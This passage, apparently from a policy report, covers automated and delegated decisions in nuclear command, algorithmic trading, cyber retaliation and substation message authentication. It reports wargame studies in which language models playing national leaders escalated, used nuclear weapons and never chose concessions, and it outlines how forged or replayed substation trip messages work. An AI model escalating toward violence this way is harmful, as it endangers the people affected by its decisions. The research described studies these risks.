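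The secrecy weakened deterrence, as it did for the film's machine. Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, feared that allies would restrict American nuclear weapons or expel American forces if they learned of the instructions. In the 1964 election campaign, the Republican candidate, Barry Goldwater, spoke publicly about pre-delegation, and Johnson denied that such authority existed. Bundy advised Johnson to make a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but Johnson never corrected his denial.

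By 1968 the plans included one called Furtherance. If the president was dead or missing, it could provide for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, even if only one of them had attacked. That October, Johnson's advisers recommended changing it so that commanders could respond to one country alone and would answer a conventional attack without nuclear weapons. It is hard to foresee every situation when writing instructions years ahead, and this plan had apparently been in place with a serious flaw.

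The United States reportedly planned in 1976 to revoke some or all of these authorities. The public does not know what remains, but unnamed sources told the Los Angeles Times in 1998 that some elements still existed (*Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*).

### The slow arrival of locks

Bombers like Ripper's carried no coded locks in 1964. In June 1962, President Kennedy had ordered the locks, known as permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO. Many of those weapons were on foreign soil, where allied troops or intruders might have seized them. The *Document Library*, an online collection from The President and the Bomb, lists a March 1963 memorandum that gave the project the highest national priority and one from August 1963 about a lock for the Minuteman, a long-range missile based in the United States.

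The Strategic Air Command resisted coded switches for fear that they would block a legitimate launch, and its bombers and missiles did not get them until the 1970s. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, later claimed that the command had set the missiles' code to eight zeros so that it would not delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this. If Blair was right, the missiles officially had a safeguard for years, but the people it was supposed to restrain had made it ineffective.

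Locks also do little against an officer with pre-delegated authority. Feaver and Geers explain that such an officer must already have everything needed to give a valid order, and so can make an unauthorised order look authorised to everyone lower down. A lock can stop a rogue bomber crew, but not a rogue general who holds the code. The United States dealt with this always/never dilemma mainly by choosing its generals carefully. The film's president has also relied on psychological screening, and his top general asks him not to condemn the whole programme for a single slip.

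### Perimeter and the human role it kept

The Soviet Union built the closest real counterpart to the doomsday machine, a system called Perimeter or Dead Hand, which became operational in the mid-1980s. Most of what outsiders know comes from former Soviet officers and from researchers who interviewed them, and some details are uncertain. In the usual account it works as follows:

1. The leadership activates the system during a crisis.
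2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as flashes, shaking ground and radiation.
3. The system checks whether its links to the high command still work.
4. If there have been explosions and the links are dead, authority to launch passes to a small team of duty officers in a deep bunker.
5. If the officers decide to fire, they launch command rockets, which fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles.

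Perimeter thus combines the film's two mechanisms by automatically delegating launch authority to people who then decide whether to fire. Schwartz and Horowitz therefore call it semi-autonomous. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite it as a precedent for automating launch decisions. In the usual account, that precedent covers the delegation of authority but not the launch itself. Soviet planners reportedly considered a fully automatic version and rejected it.

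Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who worked on Perimeter, argued that it made a mistaken war less likely. A leader who receives an uncertain warning may feel forced to fire before the missiles land, because afterwards there may be nobody left to give the order. With Perimeter switched on, the leader can wait, since retaliation will follow even if the warning is true and the leader dies.

In the threshold formula F/(F + M), this lowers M, the harm from a missed attack, relative to F, the harm from a false alarm. If M starts equal to F and assured retaliation cuts it to a ninth of F, the threshold for firing rises from 50 to 90 percent. The benefit Yarynich described does not depend on the enemy knowing about the system, so it applied even though the Soviet Union kept the system secret.

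The argument is good, but it depends on the human decision in step 4. The officers in the bunker would know only that something had exploded and that nobody was answering. They might still notice that there were few explosions or that other stations were on the air, whereas a machine with fixed rules would fire regardless. But the officers would be under enormous pressure, with no superior to consult, and would have trained for exactly this situation.

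The strategists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argue that the United States needs a dead hand of its own because faster missiles leave its president too little time. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* argues that Russia needs an automated chain of command but the United States does not. The American case is weaker while a large share of US warheads is on submarines that an enemy cannot find, although someone must still be able to send those submarines an order.

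### North Korea's law

In September 2022 North Korea adopted a law on its nuclear forces that explicitly covers decapitation. If an attack endangers their command and control, the law requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" under a plan drawn up in advance. It also gives Kim Jong Un sole command over nuclear weapons.

Kahn and Schelling would have advised publishing the rule. But "automatically" could mean either that a machine would fire or that officers have standing orders to do so, and no outsider has confirmed that either arrangement exists. Kim may simply want South Korea and the United States to believe that killing him would not prevent a launch.

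North Korea's conditions are looser than Perimeter's, because they require only an attack that endangers command, not nuclear explosions. A conventional strike or possibly a cyber attack could meet them. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, 2026) quotes another provision that allows North Korea to use nuclear weapons first if it judges that a fatal attack on important strategic targets is "on the horizon." Schneider thinks a small hint that its command system is vulnerable could be enough to make a country in North Korea's position strike first. A false alarm would be especially dangerous there, because the law does not require anyone to wait for an explosion.

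### Launch on warning and the false alarms

The United States and Russia have kept the option of launch on warning, which means firing missiles after sensors indicate an attack but before the warheads land. Launching early keeps the missiles from being destroyed in their silos, but it also creates a deadline for deciding whether to launch.

A missile from the other side of the world takes about 30 minutes to arrive. Suppose detection takes two minutes, assessment three, and reaching and briefing the president five, and that the missiles need ten minutes from the order until they are safely away. That leaves the president ten minutes to decide. Missiles from a submarine closer to the coast might arrive in only 15 minutes, which under the same assumptions would leave no time for a decision. These figures are illustrative, but they explain why former officials usually say a president would have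 a few minutes to decide.

Three false alarms show how people used such minutes.

| Date | Cause | What the warning showed | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | Data from a training exercise got into the live American warning computers | A massive Soviet attack | Satellites and radars had detected no launches; staff established this in about six minutes |
| 3 June 1980 | A faulty computer chip put 2s where there should have been zeros | Two missiles, then many more, with the numbers changing | Command posts had conflicting displays, and the sensors had detected nothing; staff established this within minutes |
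| 26 September 1983 | Sunlight reflecting off clouds fooled Soviet satellites | Five American missiles | Stanislav Petrov judged the warning false after about five minutes, and radars later found nothing |

During the American false alarm of 1979, fighters took off, as did the plane from which the president would have commanded a nuclear war, though President Carter was not aboard. In 1980, bomber crews started their engines. Robert Gates, later the defence secretary, recounted that during one of the American alarms Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, got a call in the night reporting 220 missiles and then another reporting 2,200. Carter would have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation. Brzezinski was about a minute from calling him when a third call reported that the other warning systems had detected nothing. Accounts disagree on whether this was in 1979 or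 1980.

The American cases were easier to judge than the Soviet one because in both, the sensors were right and the error arose in the computers that passed on or displayed the data. Anyone who looked at the original readings could see that nothing was coming. In the Soviet case the satellites themselves were wrong, and Petrov would have to wait several more minutes for ground-based radars to show whether any missiles were coming. He doubted that anyone would start a war with only five missiles, and he knew that the satellite system was new.

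How an automatic system would have behaved depends on what triggered it. A machine that fired when the warning displays showed an attack would have started a war in 1979. One that read the American sensors directly would not have fired in 1979 or 1980. A Soviet machine that read its own side's sensors directly would have fired in 1983 unless its rules also required confirmation by radar. Kahn's machine and Perimeter would have done nothing in any of the three cases, because they respond only after explosions. When the error is a false warning, launch on warning is more dangerous than either of them, even though a person makes the final decision.

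A machine that waits for an explosion before retaliating still isn't safe, because an accidental detonation, a terrorist bomb or a single unauthorised strike like the one in the film would meet that condition.

In the three cases, people caught the error when they had a second source of evidence or a strong prior belief, and when relations were calm enough for an attack to seem unlikely. The cases don't show that people will always catch such errors. The last condition was weakest in 1983, a very tense year. Petrov would have lost his main argument against the warning if his satellites had reported 200 missiles.

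### Schneider's crisis wargames

Nobody has records of leaders deciding what to do after learning that an enemy can disable their nuclear command, so Jacquelyn Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer used a wargame to study the decision. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023) describes the game, which 580 players in 115 teams played between 2018 and 2020. The players ranged from students to a former head of state, and about one in six reported nuclear expertise.

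Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of an imaginary nuclear power in a territorial dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario the neighbour seized a border region. In the second it invaded and readied its nuclear forces. The researchers randomly assigned teams to four groups. One group learned that it had a cyber weapon that would probably cut off the enemy's ability to launch nuclear weapons, another that the enemy had such a weapon against it, a third learned both, and the fourth neither.

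The vulnerable teams did not fire first, although many scholars had expected them to do so before they lost the ability to fire at all. No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and 9 percent did in the second. In the second scenario, 21 percent of the teams with only the cyber weapon launched, as did 11 percent of the teams that had the cyber weapon and were also vulnerable. No team without the cyber weapon launched. Players who were vulnerable and had no cyber weapon often said that doubts about whether their missiles would work made them more cautious.

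These percentages come from small groups. Based on the group sizes in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, 21 percent is five teams out of 24, and 11 percent is about three out of 26. The difference between those two groups could easily be chance. But if the cyber weapon had no effect, the probability that all eight launches would come from the 50 teams that had it, and none from the other 47, would be only about 0.4 percent.

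Vulnerability instead led many teams to delegate authority to lower commanders or even automate the launch. One team planned to "emphasize dead hand orders to our strategic nuclear forces." Another told lower-level commanders to retaliate for a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system, and meant to tell the enemy about the order. A third would have announced that every nuclear site could launch if the enemy used nuclear weapons or if "we lose the war."

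Schneider and colleagues say only that many teams delegated or automated, without giving a count. The form on which teams recorded their decisions listed 16 possible actions, including nuclear alert and nuclear attack, but neither delegation nor automation, so the evidence comes from what teams chose to write in their own words. Some teams may have delegated without mentioning it, and others might have ticked a box for delegation or automation without much thought if the form had included one.

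The game was also artificial. Teams had no live opponent, and the researchers acknowledge that the cyber weapon was much more powerful than a real one would probably be. Players also did not face the long-term risks of delegating launch authority to commanders. Still, the teams that turned to a dead hand did so unprompted, in a game of about three hours, and for the same reason as the Soviet Union.

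If commanders are to fire after a successful attack on the command system, they must be able to tell an attack from a breakdown. But in an isolated missile base, a dead line looks the same whether an enemy cut it or a router failed. The order to fire would also turn a cyber attack, which by itself kills nobody, into the start of a nuclear war.

### What AI changes

Nuclear powers could use AI to warn of an attack, advise leaders, or launch weapons. Shanahan (2025), a retired Air Force general who led the Pentagon's AI centre, reported in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that there was no evidence that any nuclear power intended to build AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decisions about nuclear use. He thought indirect use was almost certain, through intelligence, conventional weapons and planning software whose results reach nuclear decision-makers.

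Almost nobody publicly defends giving AI the launch decision. At CSIS's *PONI Live Debate*, the speaker in favour of AI argued that it suits nearly the whole nuclear command system, except for releasing weapons automatically without human supervision. She added that she was probably exaggerating her case for the debate. Leaders also have selfish reasons to keep the decision. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that authoritarian rulers are especially unwilling to hand it over, and notes that in China the decision belongs to the chairman of the Central Military Commission alone.

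Several governments have pledged to keep humans in control of nuclear use, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep such a promise. They think automation might attract weaker states that are losing ground. If such a state used modern machine learning, it would be harder to predict what would trigger its system than it was with Perimeter, which followed fixed rules that its designers could read and test. As Schwartz and Horowitz point out, people may not understand how a learned system reaches its decisions.

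The best argument that AI could lower the risk is that it could improve warning and advice. In both American false alarms, the information that showed the error was available from the start, but people needed minutes to find and compare it. Software could compare data from satellites, radars and displays within seconds and report any mismatch. Shanahan counts better early warning and more consistent tracking among the stabilising uses of AI.

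Speeding up these steps also gives the person more time to decide. In the illustrative timeline above, assessing the warning and briefing the president took eight minutes. If AI reduced this to three, the president would have 15 minutes to decide instead of ten. The human check would stay in place and improve, whereas the need for speed is usually given as a reason to weaken it.

Engineers can train attack-warning software on satellite images of rocket tests and on past false alarms, but there has never been a real nuclear missile attack to learn from. The next false alarm may have a cause that no one has seen before, as in 1983, when sunlight on clouds caused one. A system trained on the American failures of 1979 and 1980 would have checked for disagreement between computers and sensors, but Petrov's computers agreed with his satellites.

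Combining all the warnings in one program also makes that program an attractive target. Schneider argues that highly centralised networks are efficient but give an enemy an incentive to attack, and that the most dangerous cyber attacks exploit trust in data. An officer in 1979 could compare a screen with a separate radar report. If the same software has already merged the two, a single corrupted input or flaw can affect everything an officer sees.

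Shanahan expects automation bias to be worse in a crisis. A president who hears that an AI system is 99 percent confident may use the extra five minutes to choose targets instead of questioning the warning. Shanahan thinks leaders may not know that AI has shaped the assessment they are given, and he wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in work that supports nuclear options. Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists said in *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (Hirsh, 2025) that, as far as his organisation could tell, the Pentagon had no standing guidance on AI in nuclear command.

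There is less evidence that a rival's use of AI changes what leaders do. Shanahan fears that just believing an enemy has reduced human oversight could be destabilising. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a crisis game from early 2023 that tested something close to this, with players who had at least ten years of experience in national security. Varying what the players knew about a rival's use of AI had no observable effect on strategy. A crisis game may be too mild to produce the fear Shanahan has in mind, but the result is some evidence against his view. European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent how wargames can map AI nuclear dangers* suggests that compressed timelines may matter more than full autonomy.

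AI could also change how much a leader loses by waiting. Shanahan warns that it might let an enemy reliably find submarines and mobile missile launchers, the forces most likely to survive a first strike. This would raise M in the threshold formula, so firing would make sense at a lower probability of attack. A country might then have better warning than Carter's staff had in 1979 and still be more willing to fire in response to a warning.

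## Escalation between two automated systems

Most automated weapons and network defences can respond many times. If two rivals both have them, each response triggers another from the other side's system. The exchange can then grow out of control even if each side's rule for responding looks reasonable on its own.

### The escalation loop

Suppose each side answers the other's last action at g times its strength. If the first action has a strength of 1, the first answer has a strength of g, the reply to it g², and the nth response gⁿ. With g = 1.1, the number of rounds needed for the exchange to grow tenfold is

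n = ln 10 / ln 1.1 ≈ 24

At one round an hour this takes a day. At ten rounds a second it takes 2.4 seconds.

If each response is 0.9 times as strong as the one before it (g = 0.9), the responses shrink to a tenth of the original strength in about 22 rounds. The combined strength of all the actions, including the first, is 1/(1 − g) times that of the first, or ten times. That may be a lot of damage, but the exchange ends by itself, and faster systems only make it end sooner.

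Fast exchanges therefore leave no time to intervene when the response rule makes intervention necessary. Suppose officers need ten minutes to notice an exchange and stop it. At one round an hour, at most one more response would occur before they stopped it. At ten rounds a second, there would be time for 6,000 rounds, and with g = 1.1 both sides would run out of weapons long before that.

The value of g can exceed 1 without an aggressive commander. An officer may set a system to hit back slightly harder than it was hit, so that an attacker always loses by attacking. Or both sides may want exactly equal responses, but if each counts the damage it suffers as 10 percent greater than the other side intended, g is 1.1 even though neither side chose to escalate.

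If the two sides have different multipliers, the strength of the exchange is multiplied by their product every two rounds. When a system that answers at 1.2 times the strength of the last action faces an opponent that answers at 0.8 times, the product is 0.96 and the exchange gradually dies down. Against a copy of itself, the product is 1.44 and the exchange escalates. An army that tests its system only against a mild opponent could miss this danger. One side can stop the growth by answering more weakly, but it has to know roughly how strongly the other side answers and accept being hit harder than it hits back.

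Real responses are less regular than this. They have upper limits, and g can change with the circumstances, so small incidents can die out for years before one that sinks a ship keeps escalating. Nobody has measured g for real weapons.

### The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

A well-documented loop of this kind occurred in financial markets on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes while programs did much of the trading. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, wrote the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reproduces its summary.

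Prices were already falling that day because of worries about Greek government debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it already owned. The E-Mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company's program aimed to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and the sale took 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same size by the company had taken more than five hours, using some manual orders and programs that took price and time into account.

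The programs then reacted to one another:

1. High-frequency trading firms bought many of the first contracts. These firms seldom hold more than a few thousand at a time, so between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of them.
2. In those minutes they also traded nearly 140,000 contracts in total, which raised the trading volume.
3. The fund's program sold faster because volume had risen, although other buyers had arguably not yet absorbed what it had already sold.
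4. Other firms bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which carried the fall into the stock market.

The E-Mini lost more than 5 percent in about four and a half minutes. In 14 seconds near the end, high-frequency firms traded over 27,000 contracts, passing them back and forth, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The fund's program used trading volume as a sign of how much the market could absorb. By then volume was high, but buyers' standing orders had fallen to less than 1 percent of their level that morning.

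At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped all trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. During the pause, selling pressure eased and more buyers appeared. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise. The fund's program, the original cause of the fall, still had roughly 40,000 contracts to sell at the time of the pause and went on selling until about 2:51. That prices recovered while it was still selling suggests that feedback between programs caused much of the fall in the final minutes. But with only one such event, nobody can be sure that prices would have kept falling without the pause.

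The pause that covered everyone in one market helped, but uncoordinated pauses in the trading of individual shares made matters worse. Many firms' programs paused automatically to give staff time to check whether prices were real. Each pause was sensible for the firm that used it, but when many firms withdrew at about the same time, hardly anyone was left to buy. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Most prices were back to normal by about 3 p.m., and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 percent away from their earlier level.

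The trigger for the crash is less certain. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, replied that the fund's sale made up only 1.3 percent of that day's E-Mini volume and less than 9 percent of the volume during the sale. CME Group had an interest in defending its own market, but a sale of that size would probably have done much less harm on a calmer day. The US government later alleged that a trader named Navinder Sarao had contributed to the crash with fake orders, but that claim is also disputed.

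### What carries over to conflict

The firms could not have found this problem by testing their programs separately, because it arose from the way the programs interacted. Rival armies are in a worse position, since they hide their software from each other. Their systems can also misread signals, as the fund's program did when it treated trading volume as a sign of willing buyers. A weapon might treat an enemy's air defence radars as a sign of a coming attack when the enemy had switched them on only because the weapon was approaching.

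The most important difference is that the exchange could stop everybody at once. Two armies at war have no shared authority that can do this. A government can order its own systems to pause, but the other side's systems keep going, and that side may see the pause as a good moment to attack.

The exchanges could also cancel the worst trades afterwards, whereas nobody can undo a missile strike. Market crashes also tend to slow on their own because low prices eventually attract buyers, but losses in war often bring in more forces.

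The time weapons take to reach their targets limits how fast a war can escalate. If each side's missiles fly for ten minutes, a round takes at least ten minutes, however fast the software is. At g = 1.1, the exchange would then take about four hours to grow tenfold, which is long enough for leaders to telephone each other. Escalation too fast for people to intervene is more plausible between drones that are already close together, or between programs in computer networks.

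People who worry about such loops sometimes call the result a "flash war", a term CSIS also uses when describing fears about military AI. Others think these fears go beyond the evidence. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, sees a great deal of hype in claims that military AI could transform deterrence and stability. Most of the evidence on the question comes from wargames.

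### RAND's game with autonomous forces

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) describes a wargame in which human players commanded forces that included AI and autonomous systems. The players chose how much autonomy to give these systems and changed the settings during the conflict to signal resolve and commitment. The speed of the systems led to escalation that the players had not intended.

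Giving a machine more freedom to fire is a convincing signal because it reduces the commander's control, as with the commitments Schelling described. But it also gives the commander less chance to stop an exchange that neither side wants. The researchers also expected machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to calm a conflict. In the model's terms, if one side deliberately responds more weakly and the other side's machine doesn't recognise this as an offer to stop, the exchange may continue.

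RAND called the study exploratory. A single game can show that unintended escalation is possible, but not how often it would happen or whether slower systems would have avoided it. Its result also depends on how the designers expected autonomous weapons to behave, since few armies had used them against each other.

### Language models in wargames

Researchers can also let AI systems, usually large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots), make the decisions. They can then run many games and see how the systems respond to each other.

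In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) created eight imaginary nations and had one language model play all of them. On each of 14 simulated days, every nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear strikes, and could message the others. A separate model summarised the consequences. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in three scenarios that began with an invasion, a cyber attack or no conflict.

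Rivera and colleagues told all five models that their actions would have real consequences and did not mention that they were in a simulation. All five showed some escalation, and most escalated even when no incident had occurred at the start. They tended to build up their forces in response to each other and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. The escalation was often sudden and hard to predict.

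These models date from 2023, so the results offer little evidence of how current ones behave. Because one model played all eight nations in each game, any tendency to overreact appeared on every side at once, as in the escalation loop where a system faces its own copy. Rivera and colleagues warned that the wording of their prompts had probably affected the results, although changing the general instructions made no significant difference in their tests. The study had no human players for comparison, so it cannot show whether people would have been calmer in the same game.

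In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues compared how 107 national security experts and simulated players powered by language models responded to a fictional crisis between the United States and China. In a summary by Kenneth Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. They were also highly sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario, but giving the simulated players different characters made little meaningful difference. The experts also knew they were playing a game, so the study compares how both groups behave in simulated crises.

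In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) then tested newer models against each other. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Both sides moved at the same time on each turn. Each side first predicted its opponent's move, then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to represent an accident, and only the side that had the accident knew it was one.

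The table shows the share of its games in which each model reached a given level.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached full strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column covers only three cases. Each model played 13 games, and its game against a copy of itself counts twice in the percentages, once for each side. Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war in one game. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower step (a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other), and the accident rule raised it to full war. Some of the paper's footnotes describe these as GPT-5.2's own choices, but the main text makes clear that they were accidents. They still matter for escalation because an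 accident is much more dangerous when the intended action is already close to full war.

None of the models ever chose any of the eight concession options, even when losing badly. The mildest action they took was to return to the starting position, which made up about 7 percent of their choices. They did sometimes reduce the level of violence, so g was 1 or below in some rounds. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than compliance.

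GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in about one in six games without a fixed deadline and in every game with one. This resembles the human problem of having to decide before it is too late, but the deadline was measured in turns, not seconds. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different stories, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

A September 2026 article in War on the Rocks suggests that the escalation in these results comes from the objectives of the game and not from a disposition of the models. A model that has to win a contest over territory may treat a concession as a losing move. The article describes new games in which the models were given no specific goals and could describe their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. But there were only three cases with a few runs each, and because the goals and the move format changed together,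 the games cannot show which explanation is right.

If the models' instructions contributed to the escalation, the danger remains. A government using AI in a real crisis would also give it objectives, and "do not lose this territory" is a likely one. The results would then be a warning about the instructions as well as the models. Better instructions could also help reduce escalation, which would be harder if the tendency were built into the models.

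*Playing the Adversary* (2026), from the National Security Institute at George Mason University, describes another experiment, in which an AI system played Russia in an Arctic crisis against human defence attachés from NATO countries. The AI produced a coherent strategy of economic pressure and deniable operations, and put realistic pressure on the human players. It was weaker at reproducing the psychology of Russia's leaders, the friction between institutions, and volatile personal decisions. A game between two such systems might therefore be a poor guide to how a real government would behave, even if each move looked plausible to an expert.

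All these language-model games test how machines respond, but they hardly test speed. A turn in Rivera and colleagues' game represents a day, and Payne's models could finish reasoning before anything happened. The games are therefore evidence about g, while RAND's game is evidence about what happens when people cannot keep up. No study here measured both. The games also give the models more authority than most governments say they intend to. Rivera and colleagues thought language models were more likely to advise people, but warned that people who accept the advice with little thought effectively leave the model in charge.

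### MonsterMind and the wrong target

Automatic retaliation has also come up in the defence of computer networks. In August 2014 the magazine Wired published an interview with Edward Snowden, who had leaked secret documents from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency. Snowden described an NSA program called MonsterMind. Zetter (2014), also in Wired, reported that the software would search huge stores of data about internet traffic, learn to tell normal traffic from attacks, and stop foreign attacks immediately, and that it could also be used to strike back.

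The interview passage quoted in The Dish's *This Snowden Profile Is Really About The NSA* (2014) distinguishes blocking attacks from retaliating. Programs had blocked attacks automatically for decades, but MonsterMind would also retaliate with no human involvement. The public account depends on Snowden, and the NSA declined to discuss the details, as The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program* reported. Whether the agency finished the program or allowed it to retaliate is unconfirmed.

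Snowden's main objection was that the program could retaliate against the wrong party, because attackers often route their traffic through computers in other countries. In his example, someone in China could make an attack look as if it came from Russia, and the United States might then strike back at a Russian hospital.

An automated system that traced 95 percent of attacks correctly and retaliated against 1,000 a year would hit the wrong party 50 times a year. An adversary who understood the system could also cause these errors on purpose. Suppose an attacker routes an attack on one country through computers in a second, and the first country's system strikes the second. This looks like an unprovoked attack to the second country. If the second country also has an automatic system, the attacker's first action is enough to start an escalation loop between the two countries.

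Blocking cannot start such a loop in the same way, because it does not damage anyone else's computers. In the model it is a response with g = 0. It can still cut off innocent users by mistake. Blocking also meets most of the need for speed. An attack on a network can spread in seconds, so there is a good case for blocking it before a person reviews it. Punishing the attacker can usually wait until investigators identify them. Firing back immediately makes sense only if it stops damage that the defender cannot stop by cutting the connection, and even then the defender needs to know whose computer it would hit.

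## Power grids and cyber defence

In most of the cases so far, the check that caused delay was a person's approval. In an electrical substation, it can be a calculation that takes a few thousandths of a second, which for years was still too slow.

At substations, where power lines meet and transformers change the voltage, protective relays measure the current. When a tree falls on a line, a relay detects the short circuit and tells a circuit breaker to disconnect the line. In older substations the relay sends this signal over a dedicated copper wire, while in digital ones it sends a GOOSE (Generic Object-Oriented Substation Event) message over a network, under the international standard IEC 61850. According to the presentation *Protecting Time-aware Real-Time Traffic in the Smart Grid*, an operator's command may take 500 milliseconds, but a message telling a breaker to disconnect a line may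 take only 3, including processing at both ends.

In their basic form, GOOSE messages carry no proof of who sent them. An attacker who gets into the substation's network can therefore forge a trip message and disconnect a working line. Authentication would prevent this, but it has to happen within the same 3 milliseconds.

### Why the first method was too slow

The 2007 edition of IEC 62351-6, the security standard for these messages, specified digital signatures. The sender computes a signature from the message and a private key that no other device has. Receivers check the signature with a matching public key, which cannot produce signatures, so even a receiver cannot forge a message.

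The standard chose a signature method called RSA. To sign, the device raises a number m, derived from the message, to a very large power d and keeps the remainder after dividing by n:

s = mᵈ mod n

With a 1,024-bit key, n has about 309 digits, and signing by a straightforward method takes roughly 1,500 multiplications of numbers that long. Doubling the key length doubles the number of multiplications and makes each one take about four times as long, so signing should take about eight times as long. Measured times rise less steeply. *Authentication of Smart Grid Communications using Quantum Key Distribution* (2021) reports 6.4 milliseconds for a 1,024-bit key, 25 for 2,048 bits and 148 for 4,096 bits.

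A message authentication code is much quicker. The sender and the receivers share one secret key. The sender runs the key and the message through a function that uses only simple operations, then attaches the result to the message. Each receiver repeats the calculation and discards the message if the results differ.

Elbez, Keller and Hagenmeyer, in *Authentication of GOOSE Messages under Timing Constraints in IEC 61850 Substations*, compared their own measurements with earlier ones. These are some of the times, in milliseconds:

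| Processor | RSA signature, 1,024-bit key | Authentication code |
|---|---|---|
| Xeon server | 0.3 | 0.004 |
| Intel i7 laptop | 9.2 | 0.016 |
| BeagleBone Black, a small single-board computer | 5 to 7 | 0.023 |
| Raspberry Pi 2, another small computer | 10 to 12 | 0.053 |

The laptop took only 4.3 milliseconds for the exact variant of RSA in the standard, but that was still over the limit. Only the server met the limit, and relays don't use server processors. The laptop's processor is several years newer than the server's, yet it took about 30 times as long, so differences in software probably explain part of the delay. Longer keys would have taken even more time, and Elbez and colleagues note that the American standards institute was recommending 2,048 bits by 2013.

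Faster hardware could have solved the problem even earlier. Fuloria, Anderson and colleagues (2010), in *The Protection of Substation Communications*, found one chip with claimed times of 0.82 milliseconds to sign and 0.26 to verify, within the 4 milliseconds they took as the limit. But relay makers would have depended on a single supplier, export controls restricted sales of the chip, and fitting it into existing equipment would have been expensive. The paper recommended authentication codes instead, ten years before the standard adopted them.

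In the meantime, much of the industry did without an authentication check, since the standard had specified one that ordinary relays could not perform in time. SEL, an American relay manufacturer, explains that the need for speed and the relays' limited processors led to GOOSE implementations without authentication.

### Authentication codes and what they give up

The revised edition (IEC, 2020) uses authentication codes and adds procedures against replayed messages. The shared key comes from a server called a key distribution centre, and devices get a new one at least every 24 hours, according to Brunner's *Securing IEC 61850*. Devices may still use public-key methods to prove their identity to the centre, but they do so before any fault occurs, when a delay of 100 milliseconds doesn't matter. A ship's captain similarly saves time by approving an automatic mode before any missile appears.

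Herath, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Real-Time Mitigation Techniques for Cyber Security in IEC 61850*, tried message authentication codes on a test network at Virginia Tech. Checking a code took 0.38 milliseconds on average and 0.64 at most. The check stopped forged messages, even when they arrived 1,000 times a second. It did not stop replays, in which an attacker records a genuine trip message and resends it later, because the recorded code is still valid. Adding a check on the order of the message numbers stopped the replays, and the two checks together took at most 0.88 milliseconds. Including the time to generate the code, the total delay stayed under 2 milliseconds.

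The relay in this test was a program on a modest computer, so a commercial relay may perform differently. Neither check helped when the attacker blocked genuine messages. A substation needs a second path through the network to handle that kind of attack.

Authentication codes are faster than signatures, but they prove only that a message came from some member of a group, not which one. *Cyber Attacks Detection, Prevention, and Source Localization in Digital Substation Communication* (2025) points out that any device holding the shared key can impersonate the others in its group. An attacker who takes over one relay can therefore forge messages from the whole group, whereas signatures would limit the attacker to forging that relay's messages.

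It also creates a new way for a genuine message to fail. If a relay misses a key change, its next trip message may look like a forgery, and the breaker will stay closed while the fault damages equipment. Similarly, Fuloria and colleagues observed that locking authorised staff out of a substation's emergency controls could be far more serious than locking a customer out of a bank account.

The time limit is much tighter for sampled values, messages that carry a continuous stream of measurements to the relays. At 4,000 messages a second there are 250 microseconds between messages, and the laptop's 16-microsecond code fits easily. But the standard for these measurements also allows 96,000 messages a second, or one every 10.4 microseconds, and the same code is too slow for that. *A Lightweight and Post-Quantum Secure Framework for IEC 61869-9 Sampled Value Communication* (Hussain, Ahmad and colleagues,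 2026) proposes a lighter code that took about 90 percent less time in the paper's tests. It covers only the parts of the message that change each time, and the receiver compares the rest with stored values.

Speed and authentication have so far conflicted because particular methods were too slow on affordable hardware. There is no fixed minimum time for proving where a message came from. A faster stream or a slower processor can bring the conflict back, but engineers have usually been able to use a quicker check instead of removing the check altogether.

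### How far utilities have adopted it

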